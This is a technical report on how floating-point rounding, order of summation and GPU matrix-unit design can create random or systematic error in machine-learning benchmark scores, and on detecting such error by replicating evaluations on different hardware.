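# Finding systematic numerical error in machine-learning benchmark results by replicating them on different hardware

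## What goes into a benchmark score, and where can rounding enter?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Researchers and companies use these scores to compare models, follow progress, and judge whether a model has some dangerous ability. Computing a score takes billions of multiplications and additions for every word of every answer. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round nearly every result. Processors and programs add numbers in different orders and sometimes round differently, so the same model can give different answers on different machines. These differences may cancel out over a whole benchmark, but an error in one machine's arithmetic or software can push the score the same way on every run. One way to find such an error is to run the benchmark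 again on different hardware and compare the scores.

### From question to score

One example is AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, which *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used to measure how much arithmetic alone can change a model's results. The paper's program puts each problem into a prompt, with an instruction to write the final answer in a box where the marking program can find it. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an identifying number. The first part of the model, the embedding layer, is a table that supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token.

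The model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. The inference backend, the software that runs a trained model (Yuan and colleagues used vLLM), passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a dot product, which is computed by multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the products, often thousands of them. Long sums also occur in attention, which mixes information between tokens, and in normalisation, which rescales the vectors.

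After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The backend then picks one token. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) takes the most probable token, while random sampling draws one using the probabilities as weights. The backend adds the token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one, until the answer ends or reaches a length limit. Yuan and colleagues set that limit at 32,768 tokens for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

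A program compares the boxed answer with the correct one and marks it right or wrong, with no partial credit. The score is the average over the questions. On a 30-question benchmark, each answer is worth 3.33 percentage points, while on MATH500, which has 500 problems, each is worth 0.2. Evaluators who use random sampling commonly run every question several times and report the mean accuracy as Pass@1.

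Rounding can enter at every arithmetic step up to and including the calculation of token probabilities. Choosing a token and marking the answer are discrete steps, where a rounding error either has no effect or changes the token or the mark.

### Number formats and rounding

Processors store these quantities as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a significand that holds its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give smaller gaps between representable numbers.

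| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Step just above 1 | What 1.005 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0049999952 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0048828 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0078125 |

The step between adjacent representable numbers doubles at each power of two. In BF16, it is 0.0078 between 1 and 2 and 0.125 between 16 and 32. A change of 0.125 matters in the near-tie example below.

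BF16 has the same range as FP32 but coarser steps, so it rounds 1.003 to 1. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but overflows above 65,504. Both take half the memory of FP32, and Yuan and colleagues report that running a model fully in FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. These savings are the practical reason so many evaluations run in BF16.

Rounding is deterministic. The IEEE 754 standard, which nearly all modern processors follow, requires each basic operation to return the exact result rounded by a fixed rule, normally to the nearest representable number. NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors (GPUs) used in most of these experiments, explains in a white paper that every implementation of the standard must therefore return the same result for the same basic operation in the same format and rounding mode. Two such processors will agree in every bit if they carry out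 the same operations in the same order. The specialised matrix units inside AI processors are a partial exception, since their makers leave much of their behaviour undocumented. Most discrepancies between processors arise because they carry out the operations in a different order.

### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, can give different results for (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). For example, let a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1, numbers used by Yuan and colleagues. The exact sum is 1.0043, but the closest values BF16 can represent are 1 and 1.0078125. Adding a and b first gives 1.0078125, while adding b and c first gives 1.

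- (a + b) + c: the small numbers make 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which lies past the halfway point of 1.0039 and rounds up to 1.0078125.
- a + (b + c): 1.0027 lies below the halfway point and rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which again rounds down to 1.

The second order loses both small numbers because each is too small to change 1 when added to it alone. In FP32 the two orders agree, but higher precision does not eliminate the effect. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and adds them in 10,000 shuffled orders, using a format more precise than FP32. This gives 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

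Processors vary the order of addition for speed. A GPU has many arithmetic units, and most of them would sit idle if one unit added up thousands of products from first to last. The kernel, the low-level program that carries out the operation, therefore cuts the list into pieces, adds up the pieces at the same time and then combines the partial sums. For four products, NVIDIA's white paper contrasts a serial sum, ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, with a parallel one, (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄). Both comply with IEEE 754, but they can give different results. The number of pieces depends on the processor, the kernel and the shape of the matrices. According to the white paper, changing the number of threads in a block "rearranges parentheses in the long string of additions".

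According to Thinking Machines, calculating a language model's next token normally involves no operation in which numbers are added in the order that threads happen to finish. They multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices a thousand times on one GPU, and every result matched the first in every bit. NVIDIA describes the default behaviour of its own summation library similarly. The library adds partial sums in a fixed tree, so the same GPU with the same settings returns the same bits every time, while a different GPU may return different ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to thread scheduling, a popular explanation that wrongly suggests the order changes by chance from run to run.

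According to Thinking Machines, the order of addition on a single machine changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the backend processes together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but when it is small, the kernel splits each sum across several cores to keep them busy, which changes how the additions are grouped. On a shared server the batch size depends on the load from other users, so a user sees variation that looks random even though each calculation is determined by its inputs. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues fit this account well enough, since they varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, each of which can change the order of addition without a race between threads.

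### Near-ties and what follows from them

A small change in a logit usually doesn't change which token ranks first. If the best token has a probability of 90% and the runner-up 5%, their logits differ by ln(90/5), or about 2.9, which is too much for ordinary rounding to reverse their order. Rounding can reverse it when the two best tokens have almost equal probability.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from two BF16 runs on the same question. In the first run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore produced "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. That difference was ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. Relative to the third most likely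 token, "need", the logit of "have" hardly changed between the runs, while that of "know" dropped by about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. The example gives only probabilities, so the size of the logits is a guess, but if they lie in that range, rounding a single logit to the neighbouring value would account for the whole swap.

Each later token depends on all the text before it, so once one token changes, the two runs are working from different inputs, and the size of the original rounding error no longer limits how much their outputs can differ. Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born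 in "New York City". By 1,000 tokens, when the answers ended, there were 80 different texts.

Longer answers give rounding more chances to swap the top two tokens. If each token had a hypothetical, independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a swap, an answer of 2,048 tokens would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one, and an answer of 32,768 tokens about a 96% chance. Reasoning models write long answers, and Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between their top two tokens is also often very small, which makes swaps more likely.

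Rounding can also change the output when tokens are sampled at random. The backend draws a random number and picks the token whose share of the probability it falls into. Rounding shifts the borders between the shares, so a number close to a border can select a different token even when the sequence of random numbers is the same.

A model's output text can differ between platforms without changing its mark, because the marking program checks only the final number, and two different chains of working can arrive at the same one. (A platform here means the processor, number format and software that together run a model.) An answer flip occurs when a question is marked right on one platform and wrong on another. Flips can go in either direction, so a score can stay exactly the same even when several answers have flipped.

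### Random and systematic error

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled vocabulary for errors that average out and errors that do not. JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines systematic measurement error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. Random error is what remains of the total error after subtracting the systematic part. For a score this gives

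measured score = reference score + systematic error + random error

Averaging n runs shrinks the random error by a factor of √n if the runs' random errors are independent, but it doesn't change the systematic error.

The Vocabulary, as quoted by the International Association of Geoanalysts, defines trueness as the closeness between a reference value and the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements. Precision is the closeness of the repeated measurements to one another. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning has good precision and poor trueness. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO 5725) uses "accuracy" to cover both. The standard covers only measurements on a continuous scale, whereas the score on a 30-question benchmark changes in steps of 3.33 points, so its concepts apply to benchmarks more safely than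 its formulas do.

In machine learning, "accuracy" instead means the share of correct answers, and "precision" means the number of bits in a format. From here on, both words have their machine-learning meanings, and "random error" means scatter between runs.

Benchmarks also need a distinction that is missing from the metrologists' definition. Suppose a reference run, a slower run used as the standard of comparison, scores 15 of 30 answers as correct.

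- A server under changing load returns 14, 16, 15 and 15. This is random error, and averaging more runs reduces it.
- A second platform returns 15 every time, but it always gets question 7 wrong and question 12 right, where the reference run has them the other way round. Repeating the run will never remove these flips. They have no common direction, however, and over a larger set of questions they should tend to cancel.
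- A third platform has a software fault that damages long answers. It returns 12 every time, and it loses marks on other benchmarks too. Neither more runs nor more questions will cure this.

Under JCGM's wording, the flips on the second platform and the lost marks on the third are both systematic, because both stay constant when the run is repeated. But only the third platform has an error that shifts the result in the same direction each time, which is what matters for a published score. This report uses "systematic numerical error" and "bias" only for this kind of error. The flips on the second platform are platform-specific differences, and anyone who compares two machines should expect some even if both work correctly.

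### Reproducibility, replicability and two plainer terms

The terms for repeating a study are not used consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproducible when a different team obtains it with the original authors' code and data, and replicable when a different team obtains it with its own materials. The US National Academies (2019) define reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results from separate studies that each collect their own data. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, note that different fields have used the terms inconsistently, and then adopt nearly the reverse definitions. They use "replication" for getting the same results by using the code, and "reproducibility" for when an independent team recreates the same qualitative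 results.

None of these schemes has a separate term for running the same model on the same questions with a different processor. Metrologists come closer, since their conditions for reproducibility include a change of measuring system. To avoid the disagreement over terminology, this report uses two narrower terms. A repeat run is the same evaluation run again on the same platform. A cross-hardware replication is the same evaluation run on a platform that differs in processor, number format or software, with everything else held fixed, including the weights, prompts, decoding settings, marking program and batch size. Batch size is included because changing it can alter the answers even on a single machine.

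## Why can repeated runs on one machine miss a systematic error?

Repeated runs on one machine use the same processor, number format and software, so any error that these always produce appears unchanged in every run. Averaging the runs doesn't remove the error, and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

### A sum that is wrong every time

If a program adds a thousand ones one after another in BF16, rounding after each addition, the total is exact up to 256 and then stops growing. BF16 has eight significant binary digits (seven stored bits and an implied leading 1), so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The next total, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258. Ties are usually rounded to the neighbour whose last stored bit is zero, which here is 256. The same thing happens in each of the remaining 744 additions, so the final answer is 74.4% too low.

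A hundred repeats return 256 a hundred times, with a standard deviation of zero. Changing the order of addition exposes the error. If the program adds the ones in ten blocks of 100 and then adds the ten block totals, it gets exactly 1,000, because BF16 can represent every partial total along the way. Other groupings land elsewhere:

| How the ones are grouped | Format | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
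| One after another | BF16 | 256 | −74.4% |
| 2 blocks of 500 | BF16 | 512 | −48.8% |
| 20 blocks of 50 | BF16 | 984 | −1.6% |
| 10 blocks of 100 | BF16 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One after another | FP32 | 1,000 | 0 |

Rerunning any line of this table would give the same result. The lines disagree, so some of them must be wrong, but finding out which takes an FP32 sum or a count of the ones. Two machines that both added the ones sequentially in BF16 would both get the same wrong total, 256.

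Real matrix multiplication mostly avoids this problem. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, 16-bit matrix multiplication typically keeps its running sums in FP32, although some GPUs allow a few intermediate results to drop to 16 bits. In FP32, a running sum of ones stops growing only when it reaches 16,777,216.

Numerical analysts call this failure stagnation, and it also happens in FP32 with less contrived numbers. In *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026) added the first 2.5 million terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … in FP32. In 1.45 million of the additions, the new term was too small for its digits to overlap those of the running total. The result differed by 0.62% from the same sum in a 64-bit format. Adding the terms from smallest to largest cut the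 error to 0.003%.

Stagnation does the most damage when all the numbers have the same sign. When Mikaitis and Woolfenden multiplied random matrices containing both positive and negative numbers, the losses in the two directions nearly cancelled. An error as large as the one in the table would therefore be unusual inside a working language model. But repeated runs on one machine would also fail to reveal a smaller error if the platform produced it every time.

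### Five errors in one score

The earlier formula, reference score plus systematic error plus random error, is too coarse to show what a repeat run can find. A finer version has five error terms:

score = true value + shared error + platform error + platform-by-question error + run error + question sampling

The true value is the share of questions the model would answer correctly if it were run with exact arithmetic, out of all questions of the kind the benchmark represents.

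| Part | What it is | What shrinks it | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | A shift common to every platform compared, such as a fault in a library they all use | Neither more runs nor more questions | An independent reference |
| Platform error | The average shift on one platform, such as a fault that damages long answers there | Neither more runs nor more questions | Another platform |
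| Platform-by-question error | A platform's extra effect on a particular question, such as a near-tie that it always resolves the wrong way | More questions | Answer flips against another platform |
| Run error | Variation between repeat runs | More runs or more questions | Repeat runs |
| Question sampling | The luck of drawing easier or harder questions than usual | More questions | The spread of marks across questions |

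Platform-by-question errors average to zero over all possible questions, since the platform error already contains their average. With N questions and n runs of each, and with the parts independent of one another, the variance of the score on one platform is

Var(score) = (σ²_question + σ²_platform×question) / N + σ²_run / (N × n)

The expected score is the true value plus the shared error and the platform error, and neither error appears in the variance. Increasing n shrinks the last term of the variance, and increasing N shrinks every term, but the expected score stays off by the sum of the two errors, however precise the average becomes.

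Repetition often does little even to reduce variance. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times under each of two prompts on 99 LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most run-to-run variation. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures would leave more run error for repetition to remove.

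The variance formula of Zhou and colleagues has one term for differences between problems and one for differences between runs, but none for the platform. If a platform always causes a model to fail a certain problem, the problem looks hard, and if it lowers the model's scores on all problems, the model looks weaker. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. They reached the models through the companies' own servers, and their checks could not detect an effect that stayed constant across runs.

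*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which analysed the stability of scores on reasoning tasks, found that differences between whole repeats explained even less of the variance, at 1.2% when it compared reasoning strategies and 0.6% when it compared models. The unexplained variance, about a quarter of the total, probably includes chance variation in individual answers.

A second platform changes the calculation because both platforms answer the same questions. Subtracting one score from the other gives

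score A − score B = (platform error A − platform error B) + leftover platform-by-question error + run error

Subtracting platform B's score from platform A's cancels the true value and the chance effect of which questions were chosen, so the comparison can detect a much smaller shift than either score could alone. It also cancels any error the platforms share, so agreement between them cannot rule out such an error. Only the difference between the two platform-specific errors remains. If A scores three points below B, A may be three points too low, B may be three points too high, or each may be off by part of the difference.

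Deciding between these possibilities requires a reference value. JCGM accepts a true value, a value measured with negligible uncertainty, or an agreed conventional value as the reference. Nobody can run a large language model in exact arithmetic, so in practice the reference comes from a slower run in higher precision. That run can reveal a shared error only if it doesn't use the code or hardware that causes the error.

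### When repeats do vary

Repeats can still differ at temperature zero, as the thousand answers about Richard Feynman did, because the load on the server changes the batch size. Thinking Machines also isolated the effect in a single operation by multiplying one row of numbers by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, then multiplying 2,048 rows by the same matrix and taking the first row of the result. The two results should be mathematically identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669, even though each version gave the same result every time it ran. The gap was large because the products being added were as large as a million, and the positive and negative ones largely cancelled, so a tiny relative error in the additions became a large absolute one. Besides splitting sums between cores, a kernel may switch to a different matrix instruction for a small batch, and that instruction may add numbers in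 a different order.

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which group the additions for a given request in the same way however many other requests are present. Three operations in the model needed this treatment, because they add up long lists of numbers:

- Normalisation can keep each request's sum on one core, at the cost of some idle cores when the batch is small.
- Matrix multiplication can use one kernel configuration for every batch size. This cost about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library.
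- Attention is harder, because its sums grow with the length of the text and the kernel has to split them to stay fast. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 under one load and into a different number of pieces under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but inference was slower. On a test of 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard vLLM backend took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

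Later versions may slow inference less. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of mostly 25% to 45% for the SGLang backend. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own account of its model, reports negligible overhead from batch-invariant decoding. DeepSeek uses two kernels for different loads and designed the second to add in the same order as the first. *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for this feature in the vLLM backend, still labels it beta and warns that it may reduce performance.

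Batch size can affect results in a second way in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Each expert may take only a limited number of tokens, so the choice of experts for one user's token can depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. Outside language models, automatic tuning can also make results vary between runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes a feature that times several algorithms for convolution, an operation common in image models, and keeps the fastest. Timing noise can lead it to choose a different algorithm on the next run, even on the same machine.

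### Determinism is not correctness

Researchers have several tools for making repeated runs identical. A fixed seed makes the random number generator produce the same sequence each time. PyTorch has a setting that uses deterministic versions of operations whose results can vary, and stops the program if none is available. Batch-invariant kernels keep the load on the server from changing the results. These tools all reduce run error, but they don't check whether the result is correct. For example, the program that adds a thousand ones one after another is already deterministic, and it returns 256 instead of 1,000 with any seed.

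*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to write kernels, separately requires a kernel to meet a standard of numerical correctness for its task and to return the same bits for a request in every permitted batch. A kernel that regroups its additions as the load changes may fail the second requirement even though its results always stay within a small tolerance of the right one. Adding in a fixed order can make the bits repeat, but the result may still be far off every time.

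Hardware can have a fixed bias by design. TF32 is a faster, less precise substitute for FP32. On AMD's MI300 processors, the TF32 matrix instructions round their running sums down, and PyTorch documents a small negative bias that NVIDIA's version does not have. A deterministic program on an MI300 would reproduce that bias exactly on every run. The bias may never change a benchmark score, since most small errors in logits do not change which token is chosen.

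Deliberately adding randomness to arithmetic can make it more accurate. Stochastic rounding sends a number halfway between two representable values up or down with equal probability, and rounds other numbers to the nearer value more often. When the running sum of ones reaches 256, the next addition is equally likely to give 256 or 258, which average to the correct 257. Different runs would scatter around 1,000, and averaging them would bring the result closer to it. Stochastic rounding thus turns a bias into run error, which repetition can reduce. In the sum of 2.5 million fractions, Mikaitis and Woolfenden found that stochastic rounding cut the error from 0.62% to 0.008%.

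Deterministic modes can also remove variation between runs that would have revealed an error. On an ordinary server, changing batch sizes vary the reduction order, so each repeat is a weak form of replication. If the load made a kernel switch between adding a thousand ones in sequence and adding them in blocks, the results would switch between 256 and 1,000, and someone would investigate. A deterministic mode that always used the sequential order would return 256 every time.

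On balance determinism still helps the search for bias, provided that the evaluator goes on to use a second platform. If each platform returns the same bits every time, any difference between them must come from the platforms, and one run on each is enough to find it. The guarantee ends at the edge of the platform: *DiFR* notes that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, the software and the device stay the same, and NVIDIA warns that its matrix routines may return different bits on a different GPU architecture. (NVIDIA also offers a summation routine that agrees across its GPU types, but agreement by design is no evidence that the total is right.)

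### Do error bars from many seeds cover the problem?

Careful evaluators already run a model under many seeds and report the mean with an error bar. Yuan and colleagues recommend this whenever there is enough compute, and it is the right way to handle run error. But varying the seed on one platform measures only run error, the last term in the variance formula.

Suppose a model would score 80% on a fixed set of 500 questions with exact arithmetic, but a platform fault lowers this to 78.5%. Suppose also that the run variance is 0.04 per question, about what the median model of Zhou and colleagues would have at this score. A single run gives a 95% interval of roughly 78.5 ± 1.8 points, which includes the correct 80%. The mean of 64 runs gives 78.5 ± 0.2, which excludes it, so the extra runs make the evaluator more confident in a wrong result.

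An interval that also accounts for the choice of questions would extend about 3 points on either side and would again include 80%. That is a reasonable reply for a single score, but it helps less when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation from the choice of questions cancels. The fault does not cancel if the models ran on different platforms.

When a model samples its tokens at random, chance already decides the near-ties, so averaging over many seeds largely removes the effect of small numerical errors that have no consistent direction, but it may not remove a systematic error. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested this by repeating its comparison of six inference backends on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.7. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores were nearly the same as under greedy decoding. This suggests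 that differences between backends persist under random sampling, although the highest and lowest of six noisy scores would differ somewhat even if the backends were equally good.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) separates the two sources more directly. The variance in scores between backends was 0.00074 in deterministic mode and 0.00112 with sampling noise added, so about two thirds of it was present before any random sampling. This split is approximate because, according to the paper, backend and generation settings may interact. Both comparisons revealed differences that running many seeds on one backend would have missed, though neither establishes which backend was right.

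An error bar meant to show the model's own randomness can also be too wide. If the runs took place under changing loads or on a mixture of GPUs, their spread includes numerical variation as well. Yuan and colleagues point out that readers may then overestimate the model's own uncertainty.

Spreading the runs over several platforms is a real improvement. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), a proposal for sharing evaluations among many independent machines, uses a standard identity called the law of total variance. With S for the score and C for the configuration that produced it,

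Var(S) = E[Var(S | C)] + Var(E[S | C])

The first term is the average variance between runs within a configuration, and the second is the variance between the configurations' mean scores. Running different seeds on one machine estimates the variance within that configuration, but estimating the second term takes at least two configurations. The paper adds that averaging over diverse configurations reduces the bias from any one of them. That holds when the platforms' errors are independent and differ in direction, but not when the platforms share a fault. Averaging can also hide a fault on a single platform: a 3-point loss on one of ten platforms lowers the overall mean by only 0.3 points. The evaluator therefore needs to look at each platform's score separately.

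## How does arithmetic differ between processors, and when do errors share a sign?

How each processor rounds partly determines whether the errors of different platforms cancel. Most of the arithmetic in a language model takes place in matrix units, the circuits inside a GPU that multiply small blocks of numbers. (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores and AMD calls them matrix cores.) The IEEE 754 standard does not specify how these units should add several products at once, and manufacturers document little about how they do it. Most public knowledge therefore comes from outside researchers, who feed the units chosen numbers and examine the output bits.

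### How a matrix unit forms a dot product

A matrix unit computes d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_kb_k + c, where c is the running total from the previous block of products. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out how NVIDIA's units do this:

1. The unit multiplies each pair exactly. Two FP16 significands of 11 binary digits give a product of at most 22 digits, and the unit keeps all of them.
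2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. It shifts every other number to the right until all the digits line up in columns under that exponent.
4. It cuts off any digits that fall beyond the last column.
5. It adds up the columns. The register has spare bits on the left for carries, so this step loses nothing.
6. It shifts the sum back to standard form and cuts it to the 23 stored significand bits of FP32.

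A decimal example shows the effect step 4 can have. Suppose a unit keeps three decimal places and adds 5, 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0004. It drops the 4 in each small number because that digit is in the fourth decimal place, so it returns 5.000 instead of the exact sum, 5.0012.

The result then becomes the c of the next block. For 16-bit inputs, a block holds four products on the V100 (released in 2017), eight on the A100 and 16 on the H100 and B200. A dot product of length 4,096 therefore takes 1,024, 512 or 256 passes through the unit, if the kernel doesn't split it. To follow IEEE 754, the unit would have to normalise and round after every multiplication and addition. Khattak and Mikaitis suggest that the extra circuitry may not be worth adding for AI work, which tends to tolerate rounding errors.

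### What the probes found

The processors differ in how many bits remain after step 4. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) gives 24 bits for the V100, 25 for the A100 and 26 for the H100. FP32 numbers have 24 significant bits, so the V100 keeps no extra bits, the A100 keeps one and the H100 keeps two.

The NVIDIA paper gives 25, 26 and 27, because it counts one more bit to the left of the binary point. The units use that bit to hold products of 2 or more without shifting them. As a result, the sum can depend on which factors gave a product. When Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add 2⁻²³ twice to 2.25, it returned 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25. In the second case the unit had already shifted the number one place, so the small terms fell below the last bit it keeps.

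AMD has changed its design with each generation. CDNA 1 (the MI100) adds each block exactly and rounds once, to the nearest FP32 number. CDNA 2 (the MI210 and MI250) adds 16-bit products in pairs and rounds to nearest after every addition. CDNA 3 (the MI300 series) aligns and truncates the products much as NVIDIA's units do, then adds c and rounds the result to nearest.

Four small sums can tell six of these processors apart. In the table, u is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next FP32 number. The results follow from the two papers' models for FP16 inputs, with the terms in the order shown and a running total that starts at zero.

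| Processor | 1 + u/2 + u/2 | 1 + u/4 + u/4 + u/4 + u/4 | 1 + u/2 + u/8 | 1 + u + u/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + u |
| A100 | 1 + u | 1 | 1 | 1 + u |
| H100 | 1 + u | 1 + u | 1 | 1 + u |
| MI100 (CDNA 1) | 1 + u | 1 + u | 1 + u | 1 + 2u |
| MI210 (CDNA 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2u |
| MI300 (CDNA 3) | 1 + u | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2u |
| Exact sum | 1 + u | 1 + u | 1 + 0.625u | 1 + 1.5u |

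No two processors have the same row, so no software setting could make all six agree in every bit while using these units. But their results differ by only one unit in the last place of an FP32 number, or about 0.00000012.

One larger difference is that CDNA 2 treats FP16 inputs smaller in magnitude than 2⁻¹⁴ (about 0.00006) as zero. CDNA 1 and CDNA 3 keep these subnormal numbers, which FP16 stores with fewer digits to extend its range downwards. When Khattak and colleagues multiplied 2⁻²⁴ by 1 on CDNA 2, they got 0. In BF16 the same thing happens only below about 10⁻³⁸, so it would hardly ever affect a model running in that format.

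For FP8, an 8-bit format, the H100's dedicated unit keeps only 13 bits after the binary point when it aligns products before adding them. A term smaller than 1/8,192 can then be lost when added to a term of 1. The newer B200 keeps 25 bits. Precision also depends on the instruction, since one way of multiplying FP8 matrices on the H100 converts them to FP16 and uses the more precise FP16 unit. Two kernels can therefore accumulate the same FP8 inputs with different precision on the same chip, which is one reason to count software as part of the platform.

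CDNA 3 also rounds asymmetrically, unlike the NVIDIA units. When it aligns the running total with the sum of the products, it rounds the shifted number down, towards minus infinity. Khattak and colleagues gave it a product of 1 and a running total of 0.75u. The nearest FP32 number to the exact sum is 1 + u, but the unit returned 1. With both signs reversed, it returned −(1 + u), which is correctly rounded. This error shifts positive and negative results in the same direction. It is usually tiny because the running total tends to be larger than the next block of products, in which case the rounding down happens only beyond the 31st binary place.

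### How researchers checked the models

The sums in the table are examples of test vectors, inputs chosen so that different designs return different bits. Hickmann and Bradford used hard-coded test vectors on the V100 in 2019, and later groups extended the method to other GPUs. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), an earlier paper by Khattak and Mikaitis, replaced the fixed numbers with formulas that work for any format.

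A test vector can only detect a feature that somebody has thought of. To find other features, Khattak and Mikaitis used the test results to write a software model of each unit, gave the model and the GPU the same random inputs, and compared their outputs bit by bit. When they found a mismatch, they worked out the cause, corrected the model, added a new test vector and started again.

The second stage was essential because the model built from test vectors alone returned wrong bits on 22.5% of 100,000 random FP16 inputs for the V100 and 13% for the H100. That model did not include the unshifted product described above. A GitHub user reported another error, near the bottom of the BF16 range. The final models matched the hardware on every input in test sets of 10 million and in one BF16 set of 100 million.

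For CDNA 3, the model went through four rounds of correction, some of them prompted by a single mismatch in a million inputs. Khattak and colleagues calculated how much confidence a clean test justifies. If N random inputs produce no mismatch, and every mismatch rate was equally plausible beforehand, then with certainty 1 − ε the true rate p satisfies

p < ln(1/ε) / (N + 1) approximately

With 10 million inputs and ε set to one in a million, the bound is about 1.4 mismatches per million inputs. It holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. A mismatch rate just under the bound would still produce tens of thousands of mismatches when multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, because that takes 67 million dot products, each of which passes through the unit hundreds of times.

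Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently built bit-accurate models of ten GPU architectures, eight of them from NVIDIA, in *MMA-Sim*. Khattak and colleagues found that the published MMA-Sim code agreed with their own results for CDNA 3, although the paper gave 31 bits for one rounding step where the code and the hardware use 32. Khattak and colleagues' tests also showed exact addition on the MI100, contradicting an earlier report that it keeps three extra bits.

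Valpey et al. (2025), who wrote formal models of three NVIDIA generations, disputed the earlier conclusion that the units truncate (round towards zero). The models of Khattak and Mikaitis do truncate, and they agreed with the hardware over millions of random inputs, which is strong evidence that the units truncate. Such models can serve as a reference when two platforms give different results, but agreement with a chip shows only that a model reproduces the chip's arithmetic, including any bias.

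### Why truncation is a bias

Rounding to nearest sends a number up about as often as down, so the errors tend to cancel. Truncation always sends it towards zero.

The difference becomes large in a long sum. Suppose a program adds 10,000 numbers to a running total and has to shorten the total after each addition. Measure the errors in units in the last place, the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. Rounding to nearest gives an error between −½ and +½, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/12. Truncation discards between 0 and 1 unit, which is ½ on average, with the same variance. After n additions:

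- rounding to nearest: mean error 0, typical drift √(n/12)
- truncation: mean error n/2 towards zero, with a scatter of √(n/12) around it

Over 10,000 additions, rounding to nearest produces a drift of about 29 units, and truncation produces about 5,000. With a hundred times as many additions, the drift would grow tenfold with rounding to nearest and a hundredfold with truncation.

The calculation assumes that the discarded part is equally likely to take any value in its range and that the errors are independent. It also assumes that the total keeps the same sign and stays between the same two powers of two, so that the size of a unit doesn't change. Real sums break these assumptions to some extent. For example, the total of a dot product with positive and negative terms may cross zero, and truncation then pulls it down when it is positive and up when it is negative.

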